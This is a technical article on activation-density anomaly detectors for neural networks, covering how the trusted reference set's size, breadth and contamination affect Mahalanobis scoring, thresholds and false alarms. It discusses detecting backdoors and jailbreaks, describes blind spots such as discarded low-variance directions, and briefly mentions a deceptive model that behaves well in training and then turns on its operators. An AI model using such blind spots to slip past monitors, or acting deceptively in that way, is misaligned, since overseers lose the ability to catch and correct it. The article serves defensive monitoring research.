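# The trusted reference set in activation-density anomaly detectors: size, breadth, class structure and contamination

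## What a trusted set is and what a detector learns from it

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs for which a neural network produces its output through unusual internal computation, whether or not the output looks wrong. Many tools for this use activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer. An activation-density detector learns how these vectors are distributed over a trusted set, a collection of examples that its builder believes to be normal. It flags a new input if the resulting vector is improbable under that distribution. The detector is built without examples of the anomalies it is meant to catch, so all its information about what is normal comes from the trusted set.

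### Same output, different route

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the problem with an image classifier. The network may answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane, or because somebody trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. Such a hidden rule is a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. If a picture with the checkerboard also shows an airplane, the answer is correct either way, so checking the answer cannot reveal why the network gave it. Faulty heuristics cause the same problem without an attacker. A language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another may simply look for words like "not" and "never", and it will often be right.

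Paul Christiano posed the general problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. His example is a system that predicts what security cameras will see in a vault. It may predict an image of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The problem is to use a set of cases in which the diamond did stay put to tell whether a new prediction arises for the same reason. Christiano stresses that the outliers of interest lie in how the network processes an input, which can be ordinary even when the input is strange, or new even when the input is innocuous.

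Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels concede in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that "anomalous mechanism" still has no agreed formal definition. They make the task workable by specifying three ingredients: a network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network is assumed to behave normally; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. The builder of the detector has the network and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have untrusted inputs. These are unlabelled, because labels would turn the problem into ordinary supervised classification.

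Whether the builder uses those unlabelled inputs depends on the stakes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, call a detector offline if it may study the unlabelled test inputs as a batch, and online if it has only the trusted set. Offline detection suits someone who can tolerate a few failures and learn from them. An operator who must catch the anomaly the first time it occurs needs an online detector, which depends entirely on the trusted set.

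### From trusted inputs to an alarm

The pipeline has five steps.

1. Collect inputs on which the network behaves normally.
2. Run the network on them and record its activations at one or more layers. With a language model the builder must also pick a position in the text; Lyons Keenan and colleagues read the final token at eight layers of a 26-layer model.
3. Fit a probability density to the recorded vectors.
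4. Run the network on a new input, record the same activations and compute how improbable they are. A detector that watches several layers must combine their scores, as *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defence for language models, does with the distances from a selected group of layers.
5. Compare the score with a threshold and raise an alarm if it is higher.

Step 3 most often means fitting a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Write the trusted activations at one layer as $a_1, \dots, a_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers. The builder estimates their mean and covariance:

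$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i-\hat\mu)(a_i-\hat\mu)^{\top}$$

The score of a new activation $a$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean:

$$D^2(a) = (a-\hat\mu)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\hat\mu)$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance rescales each direction according to how much the trusted activations vary along it. Under the fitted Gaussian, the negative log density of $a$ equals half of $D^2(a)$ plus a constant, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by improbability. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which uses this score to find linguistic oddities layer by layer, justifies the Gaussian as the distribution that assumes least given the mean and covariance, but acknowledges that real embeddings sometimes depart from it. When they do, the distance is still well defined and can still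 rank inputs, but one can no longer look up in a table how many normal inputs should exceed a given value.

Two dimensions are enough to see how the score behaves. Suppose the trusted activations have mean zero, variance 1 along the first axis, variance 0.01 along the second, and no correlation. The standard deviations are then 1 and 0.1, and the formula reduces to

$$D^2(x, y) = \frac{x^2}{1} + \frac{y^2}{0.01} = x^2 + 100\,y^2$$

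An input at (2, 0) scores 4. An input at (0, 0.5) is only a quarter as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it scores 25 because half a unit in the low-variance direction is five standard deviations. For an exact two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of normal inputs scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so about 14 per cent of normal inputs would score higher than the first input and about four in a million would score higher than the second.

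Quiet directions rarely line up with single neurons. For example, two neurons might nearly always rise and fall together, each with variance 0.505 and with covariance 0.495 between them. The variance is again 1 along the direction in which they move together, and 0.01 along the direction in which they move oppositely. If one neuron goes up by 0.35 while the other goes down by 0.35, each is only half a standard deviation from its own mean, but the pair scores 24.5. A detector that examined neurons one at a time would miss this. *BadActs* (2024), a backdoor defence, works this way. It fits a separate Gaussian to each neuron on clean validation data and, with its usual setting, counts an activation as abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. A per-neuron fit ignores correlations but has far fewer numbers to estimate.

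The value 0.01 is the variance among the trusted examples, not a fixed property of the network, so the detector's scores depend on which examples were collected. Suppose those examples all shared a topic or a style of phrasing, and that normal inputs met in use have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the second axis. A typical input one true standard deviation from the mean then scores 25 and sets off the alarm. Anomalies inside the trusted set can have the opposite effect, which statisticians call masking, by increasing the estimated variance until similar anomalies look ordinary.

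### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a detector once it has a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs the detector flags, and the detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of anomalous inputs it flags. Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four anomalous inputs score 4, 7, 9 and 12.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
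|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 6 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 8.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Most published experiments report the AUROC instead of picking a row. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Here, the anomalous input scores higher in seventeen of the twenty possible pairs of one anomalous and one normal input, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

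Adding 10 to all nine scores keeps every pair in the same order and leaves the AUROC at 0.85, but a threshold of 6 then flags every input, including the normal ones. A shift like this can easily happen in practice, because an engineer sets the threshold on trusted examples and the inputs met in use may all lie further from the trusted mean. AUROC doesn't reflect the shift because it compares normal test inputs with anomalous ones, not either group with the trusted set.

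In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fitted a detector on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. They reported AUROC to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold, and noted that a real threshold would depend on how bad false alarms are relative to missed anomalies. They acknowledged that choosing one might be difficult when the detector has seen only easy truthful examples and must pass hard truthful ones as normal. A high AUROC from such a test is evidence that the activations contain the information needed to detect anomalies, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have set a working threshold beforehand.

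A detector can fail even with a good trusted set. The method depends on a hypothesis, stated by Johnston and colleagues, that anomalous behaviour shows up as a statistical outlier among normal behaviours. Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave a Mahalanobis detector more than 4,400 clean examples and tested it on small language models with backdoors. The AUROC was 0.943 for a simple trigger phrase that the model had thoroughly learned, but only 0.554, barely above chance, when the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The detector did poorly on the second backdoor because that backdoor hardly changed the recorded activations in a way the Mahalanobis distance could detect, not because the trusted set was contaminated.

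### One set, two jobs

A trusted set has to supply both the density and the threshold, but using the same examples for both is unsafe. The mean and covariance adapt to the examples they are fitted on, so those examples score artificially low. With the formulas above, if the covariance has an inverse, the average squared distance over the fitted examples is exactly $d(n-1)/n$ whatever the data look like, so it gives no information about how new inputs will score. A threshold that passes 95 per cent of the fitted examples will generally pass fewer than 95 per cent of fresh normal ones, and the gap grows as the number of examples falls relative to the number of dimensions.

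The remedy is to estimate the density from one part of the trusted set, the fit set, and then score the rest, the threshold set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives a desired false-positive rate on trusted data, for instance 5 per cent. Their own detector measures how the network's losses on different inputs vary together under small changes to its weights, rather than activation density. But they also split their trusted examples into disjoint parts, using one to guide the weight changes and one as the reference.

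Holding examples back corrects only for the detector's overfitting to its fit set. If the whole trusted set consists of short English questions, so do both the fit and held-out halves, and the threshold will look well calibrated until the detector is given a long document.

The size, breadth, grouping and purity of the trusted set all matter. Size governs how accurately the builder can estimate the mean and covariance, and how finely the threshold set can resolve a small error rate. Breadth is how much of the normal range the examples represent. If they miss part of it, some directions can appear to have little variance only because nobody sampled them. Grouping matters because trusted examples may fall into several clusters, by class or by task, and a single mean can then lie in an empty region between them. Purity is the fraction of the set that is actually normal, and the remaining fraction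 is the contamination rate.

### Where trusted examples come from

Some builders trust the cases they can check. Mallen and colleagues justify using easy questions on the grounds that a person can verify whether the model answered them truthfully. This makes the trusted set narrower, because it leaves out hard questions, which are usually the ones for which someone wants a detector. Checking answers also gives a weaker guarantee of purity than it seems to. The model that only looks for "not" and "never" gets many easy cases right, and these would all pass inspection and enter the trusted set as examples of normal reasoning. Lyons Keenan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, since the user has to trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs, and such a set may be hard to obtain.

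Backdoor researchers usually use curated data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and split 5,000 clean test images equally between the two parts of their trusted data. Experimenters who add the triggers themselves know which images lack them, and images from the same test collection match the normal inputs in the evaluation almost perfectly. Someone who receives a finished model from an outside supplier has neither advantage. Curators can remove only the anomalies they recognise, and careful inspection is slow, which pushes them towards small collections of familiar cases. Good results with curated benchmark data are therefore closer to the best case than to what a detector would achieve in practice.

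The remaining option is to trust whatever predates a suspected change, such as training data or logs from before an update. This data is plentiful and can cover a very wide range of inputs. It also suits a more speculative failure that ARC thinks anomaly detection might help with, in which a model behaves well throughout training because good behaviour serves its ends, then turns on its operators once it is deployed. Jenner and colleagues observe that the "trusted" data in that case is just normal training data. However, the set includes nothing from after the cut-off date, so new subjects and new kinds of user will look unusual alongside any real change in the model. The set is also free of contamination only if the change was dated correctly. And if the model was already reasoning strategically during training, the detector will have learned that reasoning as normal and can catch only the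 step from waiting to acting.

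## How many trusted examples a Gaussian fit needs

A Gaussian over activations of $d$ dimensions has $d$ means and $d(d+1)/2$ distinct variances and covariances. For a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations, that is about 8.4 million numbers to estimate, while trusted sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Errors in the means do little harm, but the score divides by the covariance, so errors there matter much more. If the estimate understates the variance along a direction, every normal input whose activations differ from the mean along that direction scores too high.

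The deviations of $n$ examples from their own mean span at most $n-1$ directions. If $n \le d$, the trusted activations do not vary along at least one direction, so the estimated variance there is zero and $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse. When $n$ is just above $d$, the inverse exists but is very inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is exactly 1 in every direction. By the Marčenko–Pastur law, for large $n$ and $d$ the estimated variances spread from roughly $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the range is 0.09 to 2.9. The score then gives the direction with the lowest estimate nearly twelve times the weight it should have, only because the sample happened to vary little along it.

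### The law for a new normal input

For Gaussian data statisticians know exactly how large the resulting error is. Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, give a short derivation. Subtract the trusted mean from a new normal activation. The difference is Gaussian with covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, slightly wider than the true $\Sigma$ because the trusted mean has an error of its own. This difference is independent of $\hat\Sigma$, and $(n-1)\hat\Sigma$ follows the Wishart distribution, which describes sums of squares and products of Gaussian vectors. Combining the two gives

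$$D^2_{\text{new}} \sim \frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d)}\;F_{d,\;n-d}$$

where $F_{d,\,n-d}$ is the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, here $d$ and $n-d$. When $n > d+2$, the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D^2_{\text{new}}] = d\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}$$

The expected squared distance would be $d$ if the mean and covariance were known exactly. The factor $1+1/n$ comes from estimating the mean and is negligible. The fraction comes from inverting an estimated covariance, and it grows without limit as $n$ falls towards $d+2$. Neither formula contains $\Sigma$, so a network whose activations vary mostly along a few directions needs just as many examples for the full distance as one whose activations vary equally in all directions, provided that no direction has zero variance.

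The examples used for the fit follow a different law. Doherty, McNicholas and White (2025), in *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances*, use it to decide how many outliers to strip from a data set:

$$\frac{n}{(n-1)^2}\,D^2_{\text{fit}} \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\frac d2,\ \frac{n-d-1}{2}\right)$$

A beta variable cannot exceed 1, so no example used in the fit can score above $(n-1)^2/n$. The textbook chi-squared distribution describes distances from the true mean with the true covariance, as Doherty and colleagues point out, but people who build detectors have only estimates of both.

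### A worked case with 100 dimensions

With $d = 100$ and $n = 200$, the fitted examples have an average score of 99.5, and none can score above 198.0. New normal inputs average about 204. The textbook threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate is 135.8, the 99th percentile of a chi-squared variable with 100 degrees of freedom. Fewer than one fitted example in ten thousand exceeds it, so a builder who checked the threshold on the fitted examples would think it too high. But about 97 per cent of new normal inputs exceed it.

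| Trusted examples, $d = 100$ | Mean score, fitted examples | Mean score, new normal inputs | New normal inputs above 135.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5 | 204 | 97% |
| 500 | 99.8 | 126 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 111 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 99.95 | 105 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 101 | 1.3% |

No fixed number of examples per dimension, such as ten, works for every $d$. When $n$ is well above $d$, the average normal score exceeds $d$ by roughly $d^2/n$, and the spread of the scores is about $\sqrt{2d}$. The textbook threshold is nearly right only if the excess is small compared with the spread, which requires $n$ to be much larger than $d^{3/2}/\sqrt2$. That is about 700 for 100 dimensions and about 185,000 for 4,096. With ten examples per dimension, the textbook threshold flags 8 per cent of normal inputs at 100 dimensions and about 99 per cent at 4,096. At 4,096 dimensions the threshold is about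 4,310, only 5 per cent above the ideal mean, so even with 83,000 trusted examples, half of all normal inputs would score above it.

Quality-control engineers routinely treat the observations used to fit the mean and covariance separately from new ones. In the statistics package JMP, the control limit for historical observations comes from the beta distribution, and charts for new observations have their own limits. For text classification, *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) instead adds the new example to the fitted ones, re-estimates the mean and covariance, and compares the example's distance with a critical value of the beta distribution. The beta distribution applies because the new example is now one of the fitted points. Both corrections need Gaussian data and more examples than dimensions. A builder can avoid the formulas by setting the threshold on held-out trusted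 examples.

Correcting the threshold reduces false positives but does not recover the lost detections. Suppose an anomaly shifts the average activation by a true squared Mahalanobis distance of 60 and leaves the spread unchanged. In 100 dimensions, a detector that knew the true covariance would catch about 88 per cent of such inputs at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. A detector fitted on 200 examples needs a threshold of about 320 to keep the same false-positive rate, and it catches about 50 per cent. Noise in the estimated covariance makes the scores of normal inputs higher and much more variable, so they overlap more with the scores of anomalous inputs.

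Collecting more data in proportion to the size of the network does not solve this. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions*, study the case of a single test point, where Hotelling's $T^2$ is essentially the squared Mahalanobis distance. They recall that the plain test is inconsistent when $n$ grows only in proportion to $d$, so the loss of power persists however large both become.

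### Language models are on the wrong side of the formula

Johnston and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. One of their scores compares a Gaussian fitted to trusted data with one fitted to test data. For this score, they first projected all the activations onto the directions in which the trusted ones varied, because their data sets were small relative to the dimension. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used about 4,400 clean examples, a large set for this literature. At 4,096 dimensions, that many would be only just enough to invert the covariance, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of new normal inputs would average about 59,700 instead of 4,096.

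The measured performance of a Mahalanobis detector on language models is better than these figures might suggest. Averaged over tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector of Johnston and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. AUROC ignores an upward shift in scores that all inputs share, so the most striking part of the error does not affect it. Poor covariance estimates may not be the main limit on these results. A second detector, which compares the density around a new activation with the density around its neighbours, estimates no covariance but scored only a little better, at 0.846 and 0.762. Its results across tasks and layers correlated with those of the Mahalanobis detector at 0.97, so the two largely succeeded and failed on the same problems.

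### Experiments that vary the number of examples

Few experiments have varied the size of the fit set while keeping the rest of the detector fixed. The clearest is in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023), which aims to detect requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional features, on five examples of each kind of request. They then held the network fixed and estimated the covariance from different numbers of examples, sometimes using thousands that a developer with so little data would not have.

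Increasing the number of examples from 60 to about 30,000 raised the AUROC from 84.98 to 98.92 per cent. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the foreign requests, the share of legitimate requests flagged fell from 38 to 4 per cent. Since nothing else changed, the covariance estimate accounts for the whole difference. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples. A 768-dimensional covariance estimated from 400 examples has no inverse, so the detector can rank inputs well long before there are enough examples to estimate the full matrix. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned classifier concentrates its activity in a modest number of directions, which a few hundred examples cover.

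For larger sets, *MM++* (2026) compares covariances fitted to 1.28 million and to 115,000 ImageNet photographs, using a mid-sized vision transformer, and reports a negligible difference. This agrees with the formula. Such transformers usually have 768-dimensional features, so even the smaller set has about 150 examples per dimension, which inflates the average score by less than 1 per cent. The comparison does not show what happens with 2,000 examples.

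### Remedies for a short trusted set

Every remedy replaces $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ with something more stable. Talur and colleagues compared several remedies when examples are few, and the table below gives the AUROC of each in per cent. The second column is the number of request types times the number of examples of each type.

| Data set | Examples for the covariance | Pseudo-inverse | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | Diagonal |
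|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad request types | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.7 |

With very few examples, almost any stabilised covariance estimate beats the pseudo-inverse by a wide margin, and it hardly matters which one is used. The advantage is gone by 1,500 examples, about two per dimension. The anomalies here were requests on subjects outside the trusted set, which tend to differ from trusted requests in many ways at once. A backdoor that changes a few low-variance directions is a harder test, and the choice of estimate should matter more there.

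The **pseudo-inverse** inverts $\hat\Sigma$ along the directions where the trusted activations varied and gives the rest zero weight. Projecting the data onto those directions before computing the distance is equivalent. With 500 trusted examples in 4,096 dimensions, at most 499 directions affect the score. An anomaly confined to the other 3,597 adds nothing to it, even though activity in a direction that no trusted example used could be good evidence of an unfamiliar mechanism. The detector also cannot distinguish one trusted example from another. When $n$ is no larger than $d$ and the examples are in general position, each has a squared distance of exactly $(n-1)^2/n$, or 498.0 here. A builder could score the component outside the span separately by its length, but normal inputs have such a component too, so the threshold would have to be set using trusted examples not used in the fit.

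**Adding a constant to the diagonal.** Replacing $\hat\Sigma$ with $\hat\Sigma + \lambda I$ changes the weight of a direction with variance $v$ from $1/v$ to $1/(v+\lambda)$. Directions with variance much larger than $\lambda$ keep nearly all their weight, while those with variance much smaller than $\lambda$ lose most of it. In the earlier two-dimensional example with variances of 1 and 0.01, an input at (2, 0) scored 4 and an input at (0, 0.5) scored 25. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they score 3.6 and 2.3, so the less probable input now looks less anomalous.

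**Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.** Here the estimate is a weighted average of the sample covariance and a perfectly round one:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{LW}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

The trace divided by $d$ is the average variance. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula for the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the whole matrix, so it needs no tuning. But squared error depends mostly on the high-variance directions, and an $\alpha$ that suits them can badly distort the estimates for low-variance ones. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a direction with a true variance of 0.01 is estimated at 0.109, and deviations along it count for about an eleventh of what they should.

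Robinson and Latimer similarly object that all such linear rules have at most two adjustable numbers, too few to fit a complicated spectrum of variances, and can fall far short of the best achievable power when the data contain many strong correlations. They instead correct each estimated variance separately, using a nonlinear function derived from random matrix theory. On simulated data and a public set of radio measurements, they report up to 50 per cent more power than leading competitors at a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand. The method is promising for language-model detectors, but there is no direct evidence that it works for them, because Robinson and Latimer did not test it on neural activations. Their main theory also assumes more examples than dimensions.

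A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance of each neuron, which reduces the numbers to estimate from 8.4 million to 4,096. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate each variance reasonably well. But in the earlier example, where two neurons normally rise and fall together, activations that move in opposite directions score only 0.49, compared with 24.5 under the full covariance.

Builders often combine these methods. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence that monitors a language model's internal states for jailbreaks during generation, first reduces the states to their principal components and then shrinks the covariance for numerical stability. Combining the methods can also make a detector less able to tell cases apart, as a robotics experiment suggests. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis detector that caught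 every out-of-distribution case but overfitted its calibration data, so it was liable to flag valid runs that merely looked different. Shrinkage and principal components made the detector more stable, but it lost distinctions it had previously drawn.

### The value of the quiet directions

Principal-component truncation keeps only the $k$ directions along which the trusted examples vary most. The formula for new inputs then applies approximately with $k$ in place of $d$, so 500 examples are enough to fit 50 directions with an error of about 11 per cent in the average score. Whether truncation is worthwhile depends on which directions the anomalies appear in.

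Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested this by splitting the distance into pieces. Let $\lambda_i$ be the trusted variance along the $i$-th principal direction and $y_i$ the new activation's displacement along it. The squared distance is a sum with one term per direction, and any subset $S$ of directions gives a partial distance:

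$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad D_S^2 = \sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

One experiment used the 512-dimensional final features of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from SVHN photographs of house numbers. The full distance from the nearest class mean gave an AUROC of 93.92 per cent. The first nine components, which hold about 70 per cent of the variance, gave 88.09, slightly worse than Euclidean distance at 89.33. Components 10 to 512 alone gave 94.05, so almost all the useful signal was available in directions that truncation would discard.

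The same directions were nearly useless for the classifier's own task. A simple classifier given the first nine components labelled 94.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as one given all 512, but one given only the other 503 labelled 20.5 per cent correctly. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the Mahalanobis distance works for a different reason than its inventors thought, which was that it measures classification confidence. A single pooled Gaussian that ignored the classes did about equally well.

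Low-variance directions are hard to estimate from a small trusted set. Kamoi and Kobayashi could estimate them accurately because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about a hundred for every feature dimension, but 600 examples would be too few. Sampling error understates the smallest estimated variances most, and the Mahalanobis distance gives them the most weight. The signal that makes the full distance worth computing is therefore concentrated in the directions that a small sample estimates least reliably, and remedies that remove the noise tend to remove the signal too.

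Newer experiments show that low-variance directions do not always help, even with plenty of data. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) used three large pretrained image encoders without fine-tuning them for the task. It computed a truncated Mahalanobis distance, keeping only enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance. Where variance was spread more evenly, so that the last direction needed to reach 95 per cent still had more than a hundredth of the largest variance, it stopped at 95. The truncated distance beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, covering four data sets and both similar and dissimilar anomalies. Three of the data sets had tens of thousands of training images or more, so a shortage of examples probably isn't the whole explanation. Bolluyt and Comaniciu suggest that a general-purpose encoder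 has many features that are irrelevant to any particular task and have almost no variance on the trusted data, so dividing by that variance amplifies noise.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the most useful directions vary between networks in a way that a simple split between trained classifiers and general encoders doesn't explain. They fitted every detector to features of the same ImageNet training images, but the features came from vision models that differed in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning. They recomputed the error rate using only the $K$ highest-variance directions, then only the $K$ lowest-variance ones. Some models came close to their best performance with a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned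 on those images did best when it relied mainly on low-variance directions. A cut-off chosen for one network is therefore not safe to reuse on another, and a builder without examples of the anomalies cannot find the right one by trial.

All three experiments used images from other datasets as anomalies. Nobody has shown that inputs that look ordinary but are processed unusually show up in the same part of the spectrum. With a few hundred trusted examples, truncation or shrinkage is still the sensible choice because the full distance isn't usable, but truncation leaves the discarded directions unmonitored.

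### If the activations are not Gaussian

The rank limit holds for any data, as do the fitted examples' average squared Mahalanobis distance of $d(n-1)/n$ and maximum of $(n-1)^2/n$, because these results are algebraic. The $F$ law and every false-positive rate derived from it require Gaussian activations, and non-Gaussian activations can harm the detector as much as a small sample can.

Suppose the activations in 100 dimensions are Gaussian except that their overall scale differs from input to input. All variances are 0.5 for half of the normal inputs and 1.5 for the other half, so the overall covariance is the identity matrix. Suppose also that the builder knows this covariance exactly. The first half of the inputs score around 50 and the second half around 150, so the textbook threshold of 135.8 flags about 37 per cent of normal inputs. More trusted examples wouldn't help, because the false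 alarms come from assuming that the activations follow a single Gaussian.

Real activations are somewhat like this. Janiak and colleagues observe that the lengths of feature vectors can vary substantially between inputs, which can dominate the covariance fit and make normal and anomalous scores overlap. To correct for this, they divide each vector $z$ by a power of its length, $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, and choose $\beta$ using only normal data. Setting $\beta = 1$ puts every vector at the same distance from the origin, which improves the Gaussian fit but makes it impossible to detect an anomaly that changes only the activation's length.

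The formulas also assume that the $n$ examples are independent. A builder who records the activations of 100 consecutive tokens from each of 100 documents has 10,000 vectors, but tokens from the same document share a subject, an author and a format, so their activations are correlated. The covariance will be invertible in any dimension up to several thousand and may look well estimated, even though the variation between documents is estimated from only 100 documents.

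## How the range of trusted examples affects false alarms

Suppose a detector is fitted on 10,000 tokens from 100 documents, all of them English prose, while the operator's normal traffic also includes computer code and Portuguese. Activations from the code and the Portuguese will often fall outside the region that the trusted examples occupy, and the detector will flag them because the trusted set lacks breadth.

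These alarms are correct under the definition used by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who count a mechanism as anomalous if it is absent from the trusted set. That definition suits the defender they have in mind, who receives a finished network, knows nothing about its training, and has only the trusted set as evidence of what the network normally does. But an operator who investigates an alarm and finds an innocent request in Portuguese will still consider the alarm false.

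### Where a missing group lands

Let the trusted activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Suppose that a group $g$ of normal inputs, absent from the trusted set, has mean $m_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$. The group's average squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D^2 \mid g] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_g) + (m_g-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(m_g-\mu)$$

For a group distributed exactly like the trusted examples, the first term equals the number of dimensions $d$ and the second is zero. Extra spread within the group raises the first term, and a shift in its mean raises the second. Both terms divide by the trusted variances, which are too small along some directions when the trusted examples come from a narrow range. For instance, a feature that responds to the language of a text hardly varies across an all-English set.

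Small differences also add up across dimensions. Suppose the builder knows $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ exactly and sets the threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate. In 100 dimensions, the group's mean must shift by about 0.6 trusted standard deviations along every principal direction before half the group scores above the threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 0.23 is enough. A group with mean $\mu$ but a standard deviation 5 per cent larger in every direction would set off the alarm about 98 per cent of the time in 4,096 dimensions. This calculation is simplified, because real groups differ more along some directions than others.

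### The overall false-positive rate

Divide the normal inputs into groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of normal traffic and the detector flags a fraction $\alpha_g$ of it, then

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_g w_g\,\alpha_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

Suppose the trusted set represents 95 per cent of normal traffic well, and the threshold flags 1 per cent of that. The other 5 per cent belongs to a missing group, and the detector flags 99 per cent of it. The overall rate is

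$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 0.059$$

The builder expected 100 false alarms in 10,000 normal inputs and gets 590, of which 495 come from the missing group. If ten anomalous inputs arrive in the same period and the detector catches nine, 1.5 per cent of alarms are real instead of about 8 per cent. The average false alarm rate also doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall. A person who writes only in the missing language sets off the alarm almost every time.

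Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. Suppose again that there are 100 dimensions, and that the missing group's mean is one standard deviation from the trusted mean along each direction, giving a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100. To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 1 per cent, the detector must let four-fifths of the missing group through, which means raising the threshold from 135.8 to about 220. It would then catch fewer than 1 per cent of anomalies displaced by a squared distance of 60, down from 88 per cent at the original threshold.

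### More examples of the same kinds

As the trusted set grows without changing its composition, the estimated mean and covariance converge to those of the groups it contains, and the threshold converges too. The score of a group missing from the set therefore approaches the expression given above, and its false-positive rate approaches a value that may be close to 100 per cent.

Adding examples of familiar inputs can increase false alarms on a harmless group missing from the trusted set, because a better covariance estimate makes the detector more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they are harmful. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, replacing a covariance estimated from 200 examples with the true one raised the detection rate for anomalies displaced by 60 from about 50 to 88 per cent. The Mahalanobis distance depends only on where an activation lies, so harmless inputs displaced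 by the same amount are flagged at the same rates. If they make up 5 per cent of traffic, the better estimate raises the overall false-positive rate from about 3½ per cent to more than 5.

A modest number of examples from the missing group does far more. Suppose the group has the same spread as the other trusted examples and starts at a squared distance $\lambda$ from their mean. If it supplies a fraction $p$ of the fit set, and one Gaussian covers everything, the squared distance of its mean falls to

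$$\frac{(1-p)^2\,\lambda}{1+p(1-p)\,\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 100$, the distance falls to about 49 if the group makes up 1 per cent of the fit set, and to about 16 if it makes up 5 per cent. If the fit set is large and the group also makes up 5 per cent of the threshold set, the detector flags about 7 per cent of the group, down from more than 99 per cent. But the wider Gaussian also makes the detector less sensitive to anomalies in the same direction.

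### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

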